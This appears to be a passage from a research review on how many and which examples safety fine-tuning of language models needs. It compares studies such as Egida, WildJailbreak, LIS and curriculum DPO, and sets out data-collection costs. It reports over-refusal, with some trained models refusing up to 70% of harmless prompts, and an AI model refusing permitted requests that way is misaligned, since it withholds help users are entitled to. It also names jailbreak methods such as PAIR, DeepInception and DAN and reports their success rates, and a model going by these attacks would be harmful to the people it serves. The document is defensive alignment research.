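The team trained four chat models: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each model first answered the training prompts. The researchers paired each unsafe answer with a safe answer that one of two other models had written in response to the plain request. They then trained each model on its pairs, which numbered between 2,153 and 6,410, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

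Training on all the available pairs lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 10 to 30 percentage points. For three of the models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs. The exception, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The researchers recommend safety datasets of at least a few thousand samples.

A model's family mattered more than its size. Before the extra training, the larger model in each family was safer. But after 1,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen 2.5 72B, which is nine times as large. Both developers had pre-trained on similar amounts of text and had already used DPO, and the researchers couldn't find a published difference in training that would explain the gap.

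They also varied how many topics and attack styles the training pairs came from. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of pairs had a stronger effect. They contrast this with the earlier HarmBench paper. At test time, results still varied widely by attack style, much more than by topic, and each model was weak against different styles.

The longest training run took about an hour and a half on one Nvidia H100 chip for the smaller models and about ten hours for the larger ones. The team puts the cost of these runs at roughly $3 and $20, which excludes the work that led up to them. Safety testing across the whole project took 1,029 hours of computing, 23 times as long as the training.

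### Over-refusal in the larger runs

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, which contains about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic and a harder set of about 1,000. Three of the four models refused at a fairly steady rate as the number of pairs grew. Llama 3.1 70B, the safest, began to refuse much more often after 2,000 pairs, and by about 4,000 it was refusing over 20% of the harmless prompts in both sets.

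The researchers then added prompts from other datasets and trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. With 50,000, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of the harder one. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate hardly changed even with 100,000, but its score on a collection of general tests fell by around 10%. A safe maximum number of examples for one model may therefore be far too high for another.

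The exact refusal rates are uncertain because the team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which it acknowledges can misclassify a reply that apologises and then helps. The larger runs changed the kind of data as well as the amount. The added prompts were an unlabelled random sample, so some may have been harmless, and training on those would have taught the model to refuse harmless requests.

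In another experiment, the researchers mixed ordinary preference data into the safety data. A larger share of ordinary data left the models more vulnerable to attack, so the researchers advise against mixing. That experiment measured only the attack success rate, so it can't show whether ordinary data would have prevented the over-refusal.

### How far the figure of 2,000 carries

The 2,000 examples are preference pairs and may cover far fewer than 2,000 distinct requests. Each pair also records one of the model's own failures, which the team had to find by running the model on the training prompts and checking its answers.

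One guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, did most of the checking, including vetting the safe replies and scoring the final tests, so a different judge might have given a different curve. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used three judges to score the same models on jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. When scored by Llama Guard 3, Qwen 2.5 7B gave safe answers to 31% of the prompts before the paper's safety training and 90% after it. When scored by the HarmBench classifier, the figures were 53% and 95%, a smaller gain. But these two judges ranked the defences in the same order, so the direction of Egida's results is probably more reliable than their size.

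The Egida study's test attacks were also fixed in advance, mostly as templates. Large amounts of data may help much less against an attacker who reacts to the model's answers. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 262,000 examples of WildJailbreak and tested it with DeepInception, which wraps requests in nested fiction. ASR, as judged by Llama Guard 3, fell from 48% to 2%. Against PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request, it fell only from 74% to 67%. The Egida study didn't include adaptive attacks, so its curve for them could look similar or be almost flat.

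Small bumps in such a curve mean little, because repeating a training run can change which jailbreaks succeed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models trained separately with the same recipe and found that their vulnerability to individual prompts had correlations of roughly 0.77 to 0.85. Changing the safety data altered which prompts succeeded considerably more than repeating the run did, almost entirely because of prompts from WildJailbreak.

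### Starting from a base model

All four of Egida's models had already received safety training from their makers, so the 2,000 pairs added to an unknown number of earlier examples. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, gives a more complete count. Its team started from the base version of Llama 2 7B and removed all the refusals they could find from the general instruction data. They then added four kinds of safety data: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound harmful, and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

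In one experiment, researchers combined 150,000 general examples with a growing number of safety examples. The first 2,000 safety examples made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 to pass 95% on a combined score for resisting harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Bianchi and colleagues needed only 500 to 1,000 safety examples to make a base model substantially less harmful on plain requests. The two studies used different tests, so the ratio between their numbers doesn't measure how much more data resistance to jailbreaks takes.

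A second experiment separates the effects of plain and jailbreak examples. All the models trained on 300,000 general examples, and the safety data varied from model to model. Both the plain and the jailbreak examples included harmful and harmless prompts.

| Safety data added | ASR, plain requests (HarmBench) | ASR, WildJailbreak test | ASR, DAN prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
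| Plain examples | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Jailbreak examples | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training on plain examples taught the model to refuse almost all plain harmful requests but left it vulnerable to most WildJailbreak attacks. Training on jailbreak examples protected it better against those attacks but less well against plain requests. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell to 1.7% partly because the same method produced the training and test prompts. DAN prompts came from another source, and 14% of them still succeeded after training on 200,000 safety examples.

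More plain examples don't seem to make up for a lack of jailbreaks. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gave a reasoning model a small amount of safety training on undisguised harmful prompts. The model then resisted several kinds of unseen jailbreak, including requests rewritten in the past tense, but did less well on WildJailbreak. A model trained on the full dataset had a similar attack success rate on WildJailbreak, and the researchers concluded that the training needed adversarial examples. The type of data therefore matters as well as the amount. A developer with 50,000 plain requests may gain more from adding a few thousand jailbreaks than from doubling the plain requests.

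### Later tests of data size

Several later studies have varied the amount of training data, though none repeats Egida's experiment exactly. In the closest, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples from a set of about 80,000, and found that 500 gave results comparable to the full set. This is surprising because Qwen 2.5 7B was the only model in the Egida study whose improvement didn't level off.

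The training method probably accounts for much of the difference. Its examples teach the model to summarise the answer it would give, check that summary against a safety policy, and only then reply. Each example therefore contains much more instruction than a preference pair with a refusal. Training also made 15 passes over the small sets but only two over the full set.

The size experiment used an easier test than the main one. It covered plain requests and three kinds of attack, including PAIR prompts tuned against a different model, GPT-4o mini. It left out attacks tuned against the trained model itself. Even after Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on all 80,000 examples, 28% of those PAIR attacks succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The 500 examples may be enough for a model to learn the checking procedure, but there is no evidence that they are enough for it to withstand a persistent attacker.

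The benefit of more data also levelled off in experiments on other kinds of model. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studied models that send each piece of text through a few of many specialised sub-networks. In most settings, training on a quarter to a half of the available jailbreaks worked about as well as training on all of them, though results fluctuated more for stronger attacks such as persuasion. For guard classifiers, *PSRT* (2025) found little benefit beyond 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

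However, ASR can level off and then fall again as training data is added. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) combined five preference datasets into a pool of 259,000 pairs and trained Llama 3.2 3B on different amounts of it. The model's average ASR on four sets of attacks was 25.4% before training, 19.1% after training on 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, and 18.9% after training on 30,000. Training on the entire pool reduced it to 2.3%.

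The same team also selected pairs for variety. For each pair, they took the difference between a model's internal activations on the preferred and rejected answers, then chose a set of pairs whose differences were large and pointed in many directions. With 10,000 pairs chosen this way, ASR fell to 4.4%, far below the result for three times as many random pairs.

The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Egida's finding that volume matters more than variety. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues counted human labels for topics and attack styles, which may not match the differences in what prompts teach a model. Egida's pairs were also already selected to some extent, because each one came from a prompt that the model had failed. A random pair from a general pool may concern a request that the model already handles well.

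Other recent work also supports training on a variety of attacks. Cao and colleagues' 80,000 examples included jailbreaks from several attack methods. A model trained with only WildJailbreak's examples was less resistant to two attacks absent from both training sets, although its training set was also smaller, at 63,000 examples. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that most new jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and report that training on diverse combinations of those skills protects well against unseen attacks.

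The benefit of careful selection also depends on the model. When Zhang, Nian and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, one of Egida's four models, 30,000 randomly chosen pairs cut the ASR of the automated attack AutoDAN from 81.7% to 6.5%. Selecting pairs for variety lowered it to 0.2%. Llama 3.1 8B had also responded quickly to training in the Egida study, so careful selection had less room to help than it did with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

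## Which examples should be chosen, and how many harmless ones should go with them?

Much of a random sample of safety data can be redundant, since many examples repeat one another. Zhang, Nian and colleagues got better results from 10,000 pairs chosen for variety than from 30,000 random ones, although in the Egida experiments the number of examples mattered more than their variety. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a set of 2,400 examples, called LIS for "Less is Safer", with datasets of up to 262,000. Half of the prompts in LIS are harmful, and the other half look harmful but are harmless.

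### How LIS picks harmful prompts

The harmful half comes from TRIDENT-Edge, a set of about 19,000 prompts generated with the help of invented personas. To choose 1,200 of them, the LIS team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. A feature often matches a recognisable concept. This SAE had 131,072 features for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, including ones for biological weapons, legal loopholes and question marks.

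Many features have nothing to do with safety, so the team compared how often each one occurs in harmful and in ordinary prompts. If feature $j$ is active in a share $h_j$ of the TRIDENT prompts and a share $g_j$ of the prompts in Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its score is

$$\text{Score}(j) = \log \frac{h_j}{1-h_j} - \log \frac{g_j}{1-g_j}$$

with a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. Features that score above zero count as safety-related. Each term is a log-odds, which emphasises relative differences. A feature found in 1% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones scores 2.3, while one found in 55% and 45% scores only 0.4. However, the score is positive whenever $h_j$ is larger than $g_j$, so a plain comparison of the two shares would select the same features. The size of the score only matters later, for breaking ties.

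This test is lenient, and 54,390 of the 77,291 features active in TRIDENT-Edge passed it. The researchers judged 40 of the 50 highest-scoring features to be about safety, while others concerned anime communities and pedicures. They accept such false positives because missing a risk is worse than including a redundant example.

The algorithm then builds the dataset one prompt at a time. At each step it adds the prompt $x$ with the largest value of

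$$\frac{\text{number of safety features in } x \text{ not yet covered}}{\text{number of words in } x}$$

This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best option at each step without planning ahead. A 17-word question about escaping justice for corporate fraud ranked eighth because it touches on fraud, legal loopholes and accountability, while a 212-word prompt that repeatedly returns to the justification of violent protests ranked 18,773rd. Without the division by length, the algorithm would favour long prompts, which activate more features and are often jailbreaks.

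To test the selection method alone, the team chose 1,200 prompts in several ways from TRIDENT-Core, a related set of 26,000. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each selection, starting from a version that had learned to follow Alpaca's instructions but had no safety training. The model gave unsafe answers to 24.3% of jailbreaks from the S-Eval benchmark after training on random prompts, and to 17.3% after training on prompts chosen by LIS. Grouping prompts by text similarity and sampling from each group was no better than random choice. Leaving out the division by length from LIS gave an unsafe rate of 16.9% on jailbreaks, but raised the rate on plain requests from 6.4% to 9.3%.

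So careful choice can make a model safer with the same number of examples. But the team ran this test with gentle training settings, chosen partly because they made the differences between selections clearer. In the main experiment, training on 2,400 random TRIDENT-Core prompts at ten times the learning rate lowered the S-Eval jailbreak rate to 10.0%, well below every result in the selection test. The number of examples and the strength of the training together had a larger effect than the choice of prompts.

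### Harmless prompts that provoke refusals

The same algorithm picks 1,200 starting prompts from OR-Bench for the harmless half. Most safety-trained models can already answer easy ones, so the team uses a loop of language models to make them harder. A generator rewrites the prompt to look more dangerous, and a guard classifier, Qwen3Guard, checks the result. If the guard doesn't flag the prompt, the generator rewrites it again. If the guard does flag it, a judge classifies it as harmful or harmless, and the generator tones down harmful prompts. The loop ends with a prompt that the guard flags and the judge classifies as harmless.

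One starting prompt was a request for help with a strongly worded message to a public figure. The generator's first version was a question about how to track an official's private schedule, which the judge rejected as stalking. The second was about how to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval there, and the judge accepted it. Another model then wrote the training answer, which explains how to find public schedules and warns against harassment.

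Gemini 3.0 Flash served as generator, judge and answer writer, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three steps. A professional annotator checked 200 of the finished prompts and approved 91%. At that rate, about 100 of the 1,200 prompts would be either truly harmful or too obviously harmless to be useful.

### LIS against much larger datasets

The main experiment trained the same Llama model on LIS, on TRIDENT and on WildJailbreak, with identical settings. The researchers measured unsafe answers on six sets of harmful prompts and over-refusal on five sets of harmless ones. They combined the two averages into a single score, F1:

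$$F_1 = \frac{2(100-u)(100-r)}{(100-u)+(100-r)}$$

where $u$ is the average unsafe rate and $r$ the average over-refusal rate, both in per cent.

| Training set | Examples | Unsafe, average | Unsafe, S-Eval jailbreaks | Over-refusal, average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 12.5% | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 52.0% | 64.3 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 7.3% | 49.2% | 67.0 |
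| TRIDENT-Core, random | 2,400 | 3.1% | 10.0% | 47.8% | 67.8 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all | 26,000 | 2.5% | 8.3% | 50.7% | 65.5 |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7% | 32.1% | 36.8% | 71.5 |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 23.3% | 28.5% | 79.4 |

LIS has the highest combined score, but training on even 2,400 random TRIDENT prompts led to fewer unsafe answers. The TRIDENT prompts also made the model refuse about half of the harmless test prompts, compared with 28% for LIS. Those test prompts were written to provoke refusals, so these models would refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests. A developer who cares more about preventing harmful answers than about avoiding extra refusals could reasonably prefer TRIDENT.

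LIS contains only 1,200 harmful prompts, so the team also trained a model on 2,400 harmful prompts selected in the same way, with no harmless ones. That model gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a model trained on random prompts from the same source. It also over-refused slightly more often, at 56.5%. Choosing harmful prompts by their features therefore hardly improved safety in this setting, and most of LIS's advantage over TRIDENT comes from its harmless half.

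Training with LIS gave a lower average unsafe rate than training on WildJailbreak, 4.4% compared with 10.8%. Random TRIDENT prompts gave an even lower rate, so the source of the prompts and answers seems to matter more here than the selection algorithm. The comparison also used WildJailbreak without the general instruction data that its makers mixed in.

On Llama, LIS's lead over WildJailbreak in the combined score is fragile. One of the five over-refusal tests, FalseReject, comes from a project that inspired the LIS team's method for generating harmless prompts. Over-refusal on that test was 10.5% with LIS and 48.7% with WildJailbreak, while on XSTest it was 34.8% with LIS and 6.4% with WildJailbreak. Without FalseReject, LIS would score 79.5 and WildJailbreak 82.4. The team also rebuilt LIS using a version of the SAE with extra training on safety text. With FalseReject included, the new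 dataset scored 79.4, level with WildJailbreak.

The results on Qwen3.5-9B, a base model from Alibaba, are more convincing. LIS scored 87.1 and WildJailbreak 79.7, and LIS would stay ahead without FalseReject. But almost all of the gain here was in usefulness. The average unsafe rates were 9.7% for LIS and 10.1% for WildJailbreak, while random TRIDENT prompts gave about 5%.

### The return on volume

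In the same experiment, some models gained little from more data of the same kind. Going from 2,400 to 19,000 TRIDENT-Edge examples cut Llama's unsafe rate on S-Eval jailbreaks from 8.1% to 7.3%, or about 0.05 percentage points per thousand added examples. Going from 2,400 to 262,000 WildJailbreak examples cut it from 32.1% to 23.3%, or about 0.03 points per thousand. The WildJailbreak improvement is large in total, but it took 109 times as much data and still left Llama far less safe than 2,400 random TRIDENT prompts did.

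The gain from extra data varies by model. Adding the TRIDENT-Edge data lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 13.4% to 8.8%, five times the gain for Llama. But the full TRIDENT-Core set was no better than a random 2,400 of its prompts, so the size of the dataset alone would not have shown where to stop.

Small datasets take less computing time to train on. Li, Yu and colleagues report 0.99 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for LIS, 11.5 for TRIDENT and 289.2 for WildJailbreak, all on Nvidia H20 chips. But the two larger figures come from the original training recipes, not the identical settings used for the scores above. The TRIDENT recipe makes seven passes over the data instead of two, and the WildJailbreak recipe includes a large general instruction dataset. LIS was added to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and its 0.99 hours exclude that earlier training. The difference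 due to safety data alone is therefore smaller than 292 to 1. Selecting the prompts adds little time, since the SAE takes about 11 milliseconds per prompt, or under four minutes for all of TRIDENT-Edge.

### Choosing by the answer and the topic

A simpler approach is to label only whether each request is harmful and whether the answer refuses it. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) did this in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, sorting the 2,483 safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues into four types. Some requests in this safety dataset were harmless, such as one to demonstrate how to cook something.

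The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 safety examples of a single type, and repeated this with ten random draws. Of these types, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Their strongest method overall, behaviour-aware sampling, draws only these refusals, evenly from different harm categories. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the SALAD-Bench jailbreaks against models trained with this method. Without any safety examples, the ASR was about 58%.

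| Safety examples added | ASR, random choice | ASR, refusals balanced by harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Choosing the examples improves safety itself, most of all at about 100 to 150 examples. Interpolating between the reported results suggests that 150 chosen examples do about as well as 200 random ones. By 500, the difference was within the variation between random draws. A developer who can add another hundred refusals could skip the selection and get a safer model than the smaller chosen set would produce.

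The paper, which also circulates as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), reports a headline 41% reduction in harmfulness from adding 100 examples picked by a related method. Adding 100 random examples gave a 22% reduction. The abstract gives the addition as 0.05% of the training data, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%. The paper also reports gains on four other models. Adding 100 balanced refusals gave harm scores 3 to 16% lower than adding 100 random examples did.

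### Choosing by the model's own directions

A set of jailbreak prompts that looks varied to a person may contain a lot of repetition for a model. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded Mistral-7B-Instruct's activations at one middle layer. Prompts from different human-defined attack families often produced similar activations.

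The team reduced each list of activations to its position along the 25 directions in which the prompts varied most. These directions, which they treat as the model's own "skills", accounted for 73% of the variation. They then picked training prompts that lay far apart, adding at each step

$$i_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{i \notin S} \; \min_{j \in S} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

where $S$ is the set chosen so far and $z_i$ is the position of prompt $i$. The rule finds each remaining prompt's nearest neighbour in the set and adds the prompt whose nearest neighbour is furthest away. Unlike the LIS algorithm, it uses no measure of which differences concern safety.

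The researchers trained Mistral on a fixed set of harmless instructions plus 50 to 100 jailbreaks, then counted explicit refusals on two tests of 2,000 attacks each. On WildJailbreak, the model refused 141 attacks after training with 50 chosen jailbreaks and 125 after training with 50 random ones. With 100 jailbreaks, it refused 498 and 461, respectively. On the second test, built from combinations of attack skills, it refused 940 attacks with 100 chosen jailbreaks and 905 with 100 random ones.

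Models trained on chosen prompts refused more attacks than those trained on random ones in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than 37 refusals, or 1.9% of the attacks. Adding data had a much greater effect. Increasing the number of random jailbreaks from 50 to 60 tripled refusals on WildJailbreak, from 125 to 376. With 60 to 90 jailbreaks, choosing them well helped about as much as adding 6 to 14 random ones on WildJailbreak, but only as much as adding one to three on the second test. Even the best of these models explicitly refused only a quarter of the WildJailbreak attacks.

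### Ordering the examples instead of discarding them

A developer can also keep the whole dataset and change the order of training. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, start with easy preference pairs and move on to hard ones. They first had to clean the data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers as preferred even when both were harmful. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected answers were safe. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

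To measure difficulty, they let the untrained model answer each prompt and used a text-comparison model to turn the answers into lists of numbers, or embeddings. The margin for a pair is

$$m = \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{safe}}) - \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $\cos$ measures the similarity of two embeddings. If the model's own answer resembles the safe one, the margin is high and the pair counts as easy. This makes the order specific to each model.

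Training uses DPO in three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Within a stage, the pool of available pairs grows with the square root of the time elapsed, so half of them are available after a quarter of the stage, and hard pairs are added more and more slowly. The model trained in each stage becomes the reference model for the next.

The team tested this on three models whose refusals other developers had removed. With about 7,400 pairs, the average harmful response rate on three outside benchmarks was 23.5% after ordinary DPO and 9.9% with the curriculum. The average attack success rate across five kinds of jailbreak fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed close to zero, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by one to three points.

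The curriculum helped most with harms that were rare in the training data. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, yet the curriculum cut harmful answers about them from 24.2% to 3.8%. Better training on existing pairs may therefore partly replace collecting more examples of each harm.

In a separate run, the researchers gave the curriculum less data. The table shows harmful response rates averaged over the same three benchmarks.

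| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Curriculum, 50% of pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Curriculum, 75% of pairs | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Curriculum, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

With 75% of the pairs, the curriculum beat ordinary DPO trained on the full set, for both models and on every benchmark. Adding the other 25% cut Qwen's harmful answers from 16.1% to 4.0% but made no clear difference for Llama. With only half the pairs, the curriculum did worse than ordinary DPO for Qwen. Each figure comes from one training run, and in the main experiment ordinary DPO's results for Qwen on one benchmark varied by about ten points between runs. On a noisier dataset of 45,175 pairs, the curriculum with half the data beat ordinary DPO with all of it.

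These methods don't give a developer with a large, good pool of examples a safety reason to discard most of it. Models trained on the chosen sets were safer than models trained on random sets of the same size, and sometimes safer than models trained on a larger set from a poorer source or with a worse training method. A small set makes more sense when examples are expensive or when extra harmful examples cause over-refusal.

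### Balancing harmful and harmless examples

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that OpenAI researchers trained while preparing a comparison for their own method. It was trained on people's ratings of several answers to each prompt, and safety examples made up only 1% of its data. The chatbot trained with it still refused every harmless prompt in their safety evaluation.

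The data included harmless prompts, but only a third of them had a refusal among their poorly rated answers, so the data contained three times as many highly rated refusals as poorly rated ones. The reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The team fixed this by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal. A harmless prompt thus does little to prevent over-refusal unless the training also penalises refusing it. In preference optimisation, that would mean using a refusal as the rejected answer.

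Their own method adds a second reward, based on written rules, to the ordinary one. A language model estimates whether an answer has certain properties, such as an apology or a judgemental tone, and the second reward is a weighted sum of these estimates. The weights depend on whether the model should refuse the prompt or answer it. By default, the training used about 2,700 prompts to refuse, the same number to answer, and about 500 on self-harm that required a sympathetic refusal.

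In human evaluations, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and over-refused in 3.0%. The model trained on the corrected human ratings reached 100% but over-refused in 15.3%. Mu and colleagues then varied the mixture. Increasing the share of prompts the model should refuse, relative to harmless ones, made it safer but increased over-refusal. Training on more safety prompts in total improved safety and only slightly increased over-refusal. Raising the number of self-harm prompts to match the number of harmless ones improved the style of self-harm refusals without affecting the other measures.

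Li, Yu and colleagues looked for the best ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in supervised fine-tuning. They first trained on harmful prompts alone. The unsafe rate on held-out prompts from the same source fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.0% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 1,800. They then added harmless prompts.

| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
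| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 1.10% | 2.8% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,200 | 1,400 | 1.20% | 1.8% |

An equal split of harmful and harmless examples removed most of the over-refusal while raising the rate of unsafe answers by a quarter of a percentage point. Nearby ratios did almost as well, so these results support using roughly equal numbers rather than an exact ratio. Training on harmless prompts alone was not enough. In the main experiment, a model trained on 2,400 of them still had an average unsafe rate of 27.4% and refused 18.1% of the harmless test prompts.

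The kind of harmless example matters too. When the team used a language model to identify safety-related SAE features, instead of comparing the features' frequencies, training on the resulting dataset made models about as safe, but over-refusal on Llama rose from 27.7% to 39.1%. The language model's list of features seems to have worked poorly for choosing harmless prompts.

Harmless examples also change how a model handles attacks. About 65% of the answers in LIS's harmless half end with a sentence expressing hope that the reply helps. After training on all of LIS, the model ended 20% of its safe answers to S-Eval jailbreaks the same way, but it never did so when trained without the harmless half. Training with the harmless half had apparently taught the model to treat some jailbreaks like borderline requests, helping with the legitimate part and declining the rest.

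Protection against over-refusal also weakens on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The model trained on the equal mixture refused 1.4% of new harmless prompts generated by the same process as its training data. On the five outside tests, the final LIS model, trained with stronger settings, refused 27.7% of harmless prompts on average, and 51.9% on the hardest test, EvoRefuse.

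## What does it cost to collect and label harmful examples?

Most of the experiments so far reused harmful requests that others had already paid for. A developer who needs requests that aren't in any public dataset has to write or find them, obtain answers, pay people to judge those answers, remove duplicates and store the data securely. Some answers, such as those about weapons, need a specialist to judge them.

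### Two large datasets made by people

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the US to attack its language models in conversation, a practice known as red teaming (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). At each turn, workers picked the more harmful of two possible replies, which gave Anthropic comparisons for training. Afterwards, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Most workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. Another 17 came through Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

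The project produced 38,961 attacks. The workers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attack, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Workers considered only about 35% of their attacks successful, so each success cost at least $4.40 in pay. That cost rises as models get safer, and would have been about $31 if only 5% of attacks had succeeded. The increase affects methods like Egida's, which learn only from prompts that the model fails on.

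Paying workers per task also rewarded speed. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one thing after another, so the dataset contains far fewer distinct ideas than attacks.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), at Peking University, built *BeaverTails* using opening questions from those conversations, along with other prompts. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, answered each question several times. A contractor then hired 70 full-time workers from a pool of about 200 to check every question-answer pair against 14 harm categories. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers also ranked the answers to each question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

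BeaverTails contains 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, which come from 16,851 prompts. The pairs have 333,963 labels in total, an average of 3.3 each, and people often mistake this total for the number of pairs.

The workers earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from a sibling project, gives the same wages and describes them as 1.98 to 2.56 times the local average. Ji and colleagues cite a minimum wage of $3.55 in Beijing, which produces the same ratios, so the comparison is probably with the minimum wage rather than the average.

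Good labels took a lot of supervision. The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks, when workers were judging safety and ranking answers in a single step. The workers disagreed with the researchers about, for example, whether a harmless answer also had to be correct. Separating the two tasks and splitting the safety judgement into 14 smaller questions helped considerably. Over two months, the workers' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

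### A worked budget

The cost $C$ of a new dataset can be written as

$$C = F + N\left[w + v\,(r\ell + fe)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost, $N$ is the number of distinct requests and $w$ is the cost of writing one. Each request appears in $v$ versions, including the plain one, and each version gets one answer. Each answer gets $r$ labels at $\ell$ each, and a share $f$ of the answers also goes to an expert at $e$ each.

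The budget below uses $1.70 for writing, the midpoint of what Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers per conversation. Each label costs 15 cents, the price in *The Point of No Return* (2026), where crowdworkers judged about one excerpt of a model's reasoning per minute. Each answer gets three labels, as in the Egida study. The figures for expert review are assumptions: 5% of answers need a ten-minute check by someone who charges $100 an hour.

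| Part | 1,000 plain requests | 10,000 plain requests | 1,000 requests in 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requests | $1,700 | $17,000 | $1,700 |
| Ordinary labels | $450 | $4,500 | $9,000 |
| Expert review | $833 | $8,333 | $16,667 |
| Total, without fixed costs | $2,983 | $29,833 | $27,367 |

Writing requests remains the largest cost when a dataset grows by adding new plain requests, but judging the answers becomes the largest when it grows by disguising the same requests, reaching 94% of the total in the last column. Expert review is so expensive per answer that its total cost exceeds that of ordinary labelling once more than about 3% of answers need it.

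The table leaves out the cost of writing answers because models can do it cheaply, as they did for Egida. Paying a person the Upwork rate of $20 an hour to spend ten minutes on each safe answer would add $3.33 per answer, about twice the cost of writing a request. Software also handles most of the search for duplicates. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how much two texts overlap, though they also reviewed every request by hand.

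Fifteen cents is probably too little for a label on long or disturbing text. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI paid the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour to label such text. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or 45 to 75 cents a passage. Sama said they had to get through 70, or $1.61 each. Sama's figure fits the totals better, since OpenAI put the contracts at about $150,000 and had sent tens of thousands of passages, although more than one person may have read each. At $1.61 a label, labelling would cost more than writing in all three columns.

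Fixed costs can be larger than everything in the table. Anthropic's engineering and computing cost at least $540,000, including building the interface and training and running the models under attack. A team that uses existing tools would pay much less. Secure storage is also largely a fixed cost, since the access controls that protect 1,000 dangerous documents can also protect 10,000. The first examples are therefore the most expensive, and adding more of the same kind is fairly cheap.

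Many newer datasets, such as LIS, use people mainly to check models' work. Of the safety datasets that Li, Yu and colleagues compare with LIS, they describe only BeaverTails as having human labels. Developers use machine-written data too. For example, the recipe for Olmo 3 includes WildJailbreak, which a language model wrote by applying tactics from real users' logs to new requests.

### How disagreement limits the value of more labels

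People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, even when they have written guidelines. The BeaverTails workers agreed with one another on 82% of safety labels. When they chose which of two answers was less harmful, they agreed only 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

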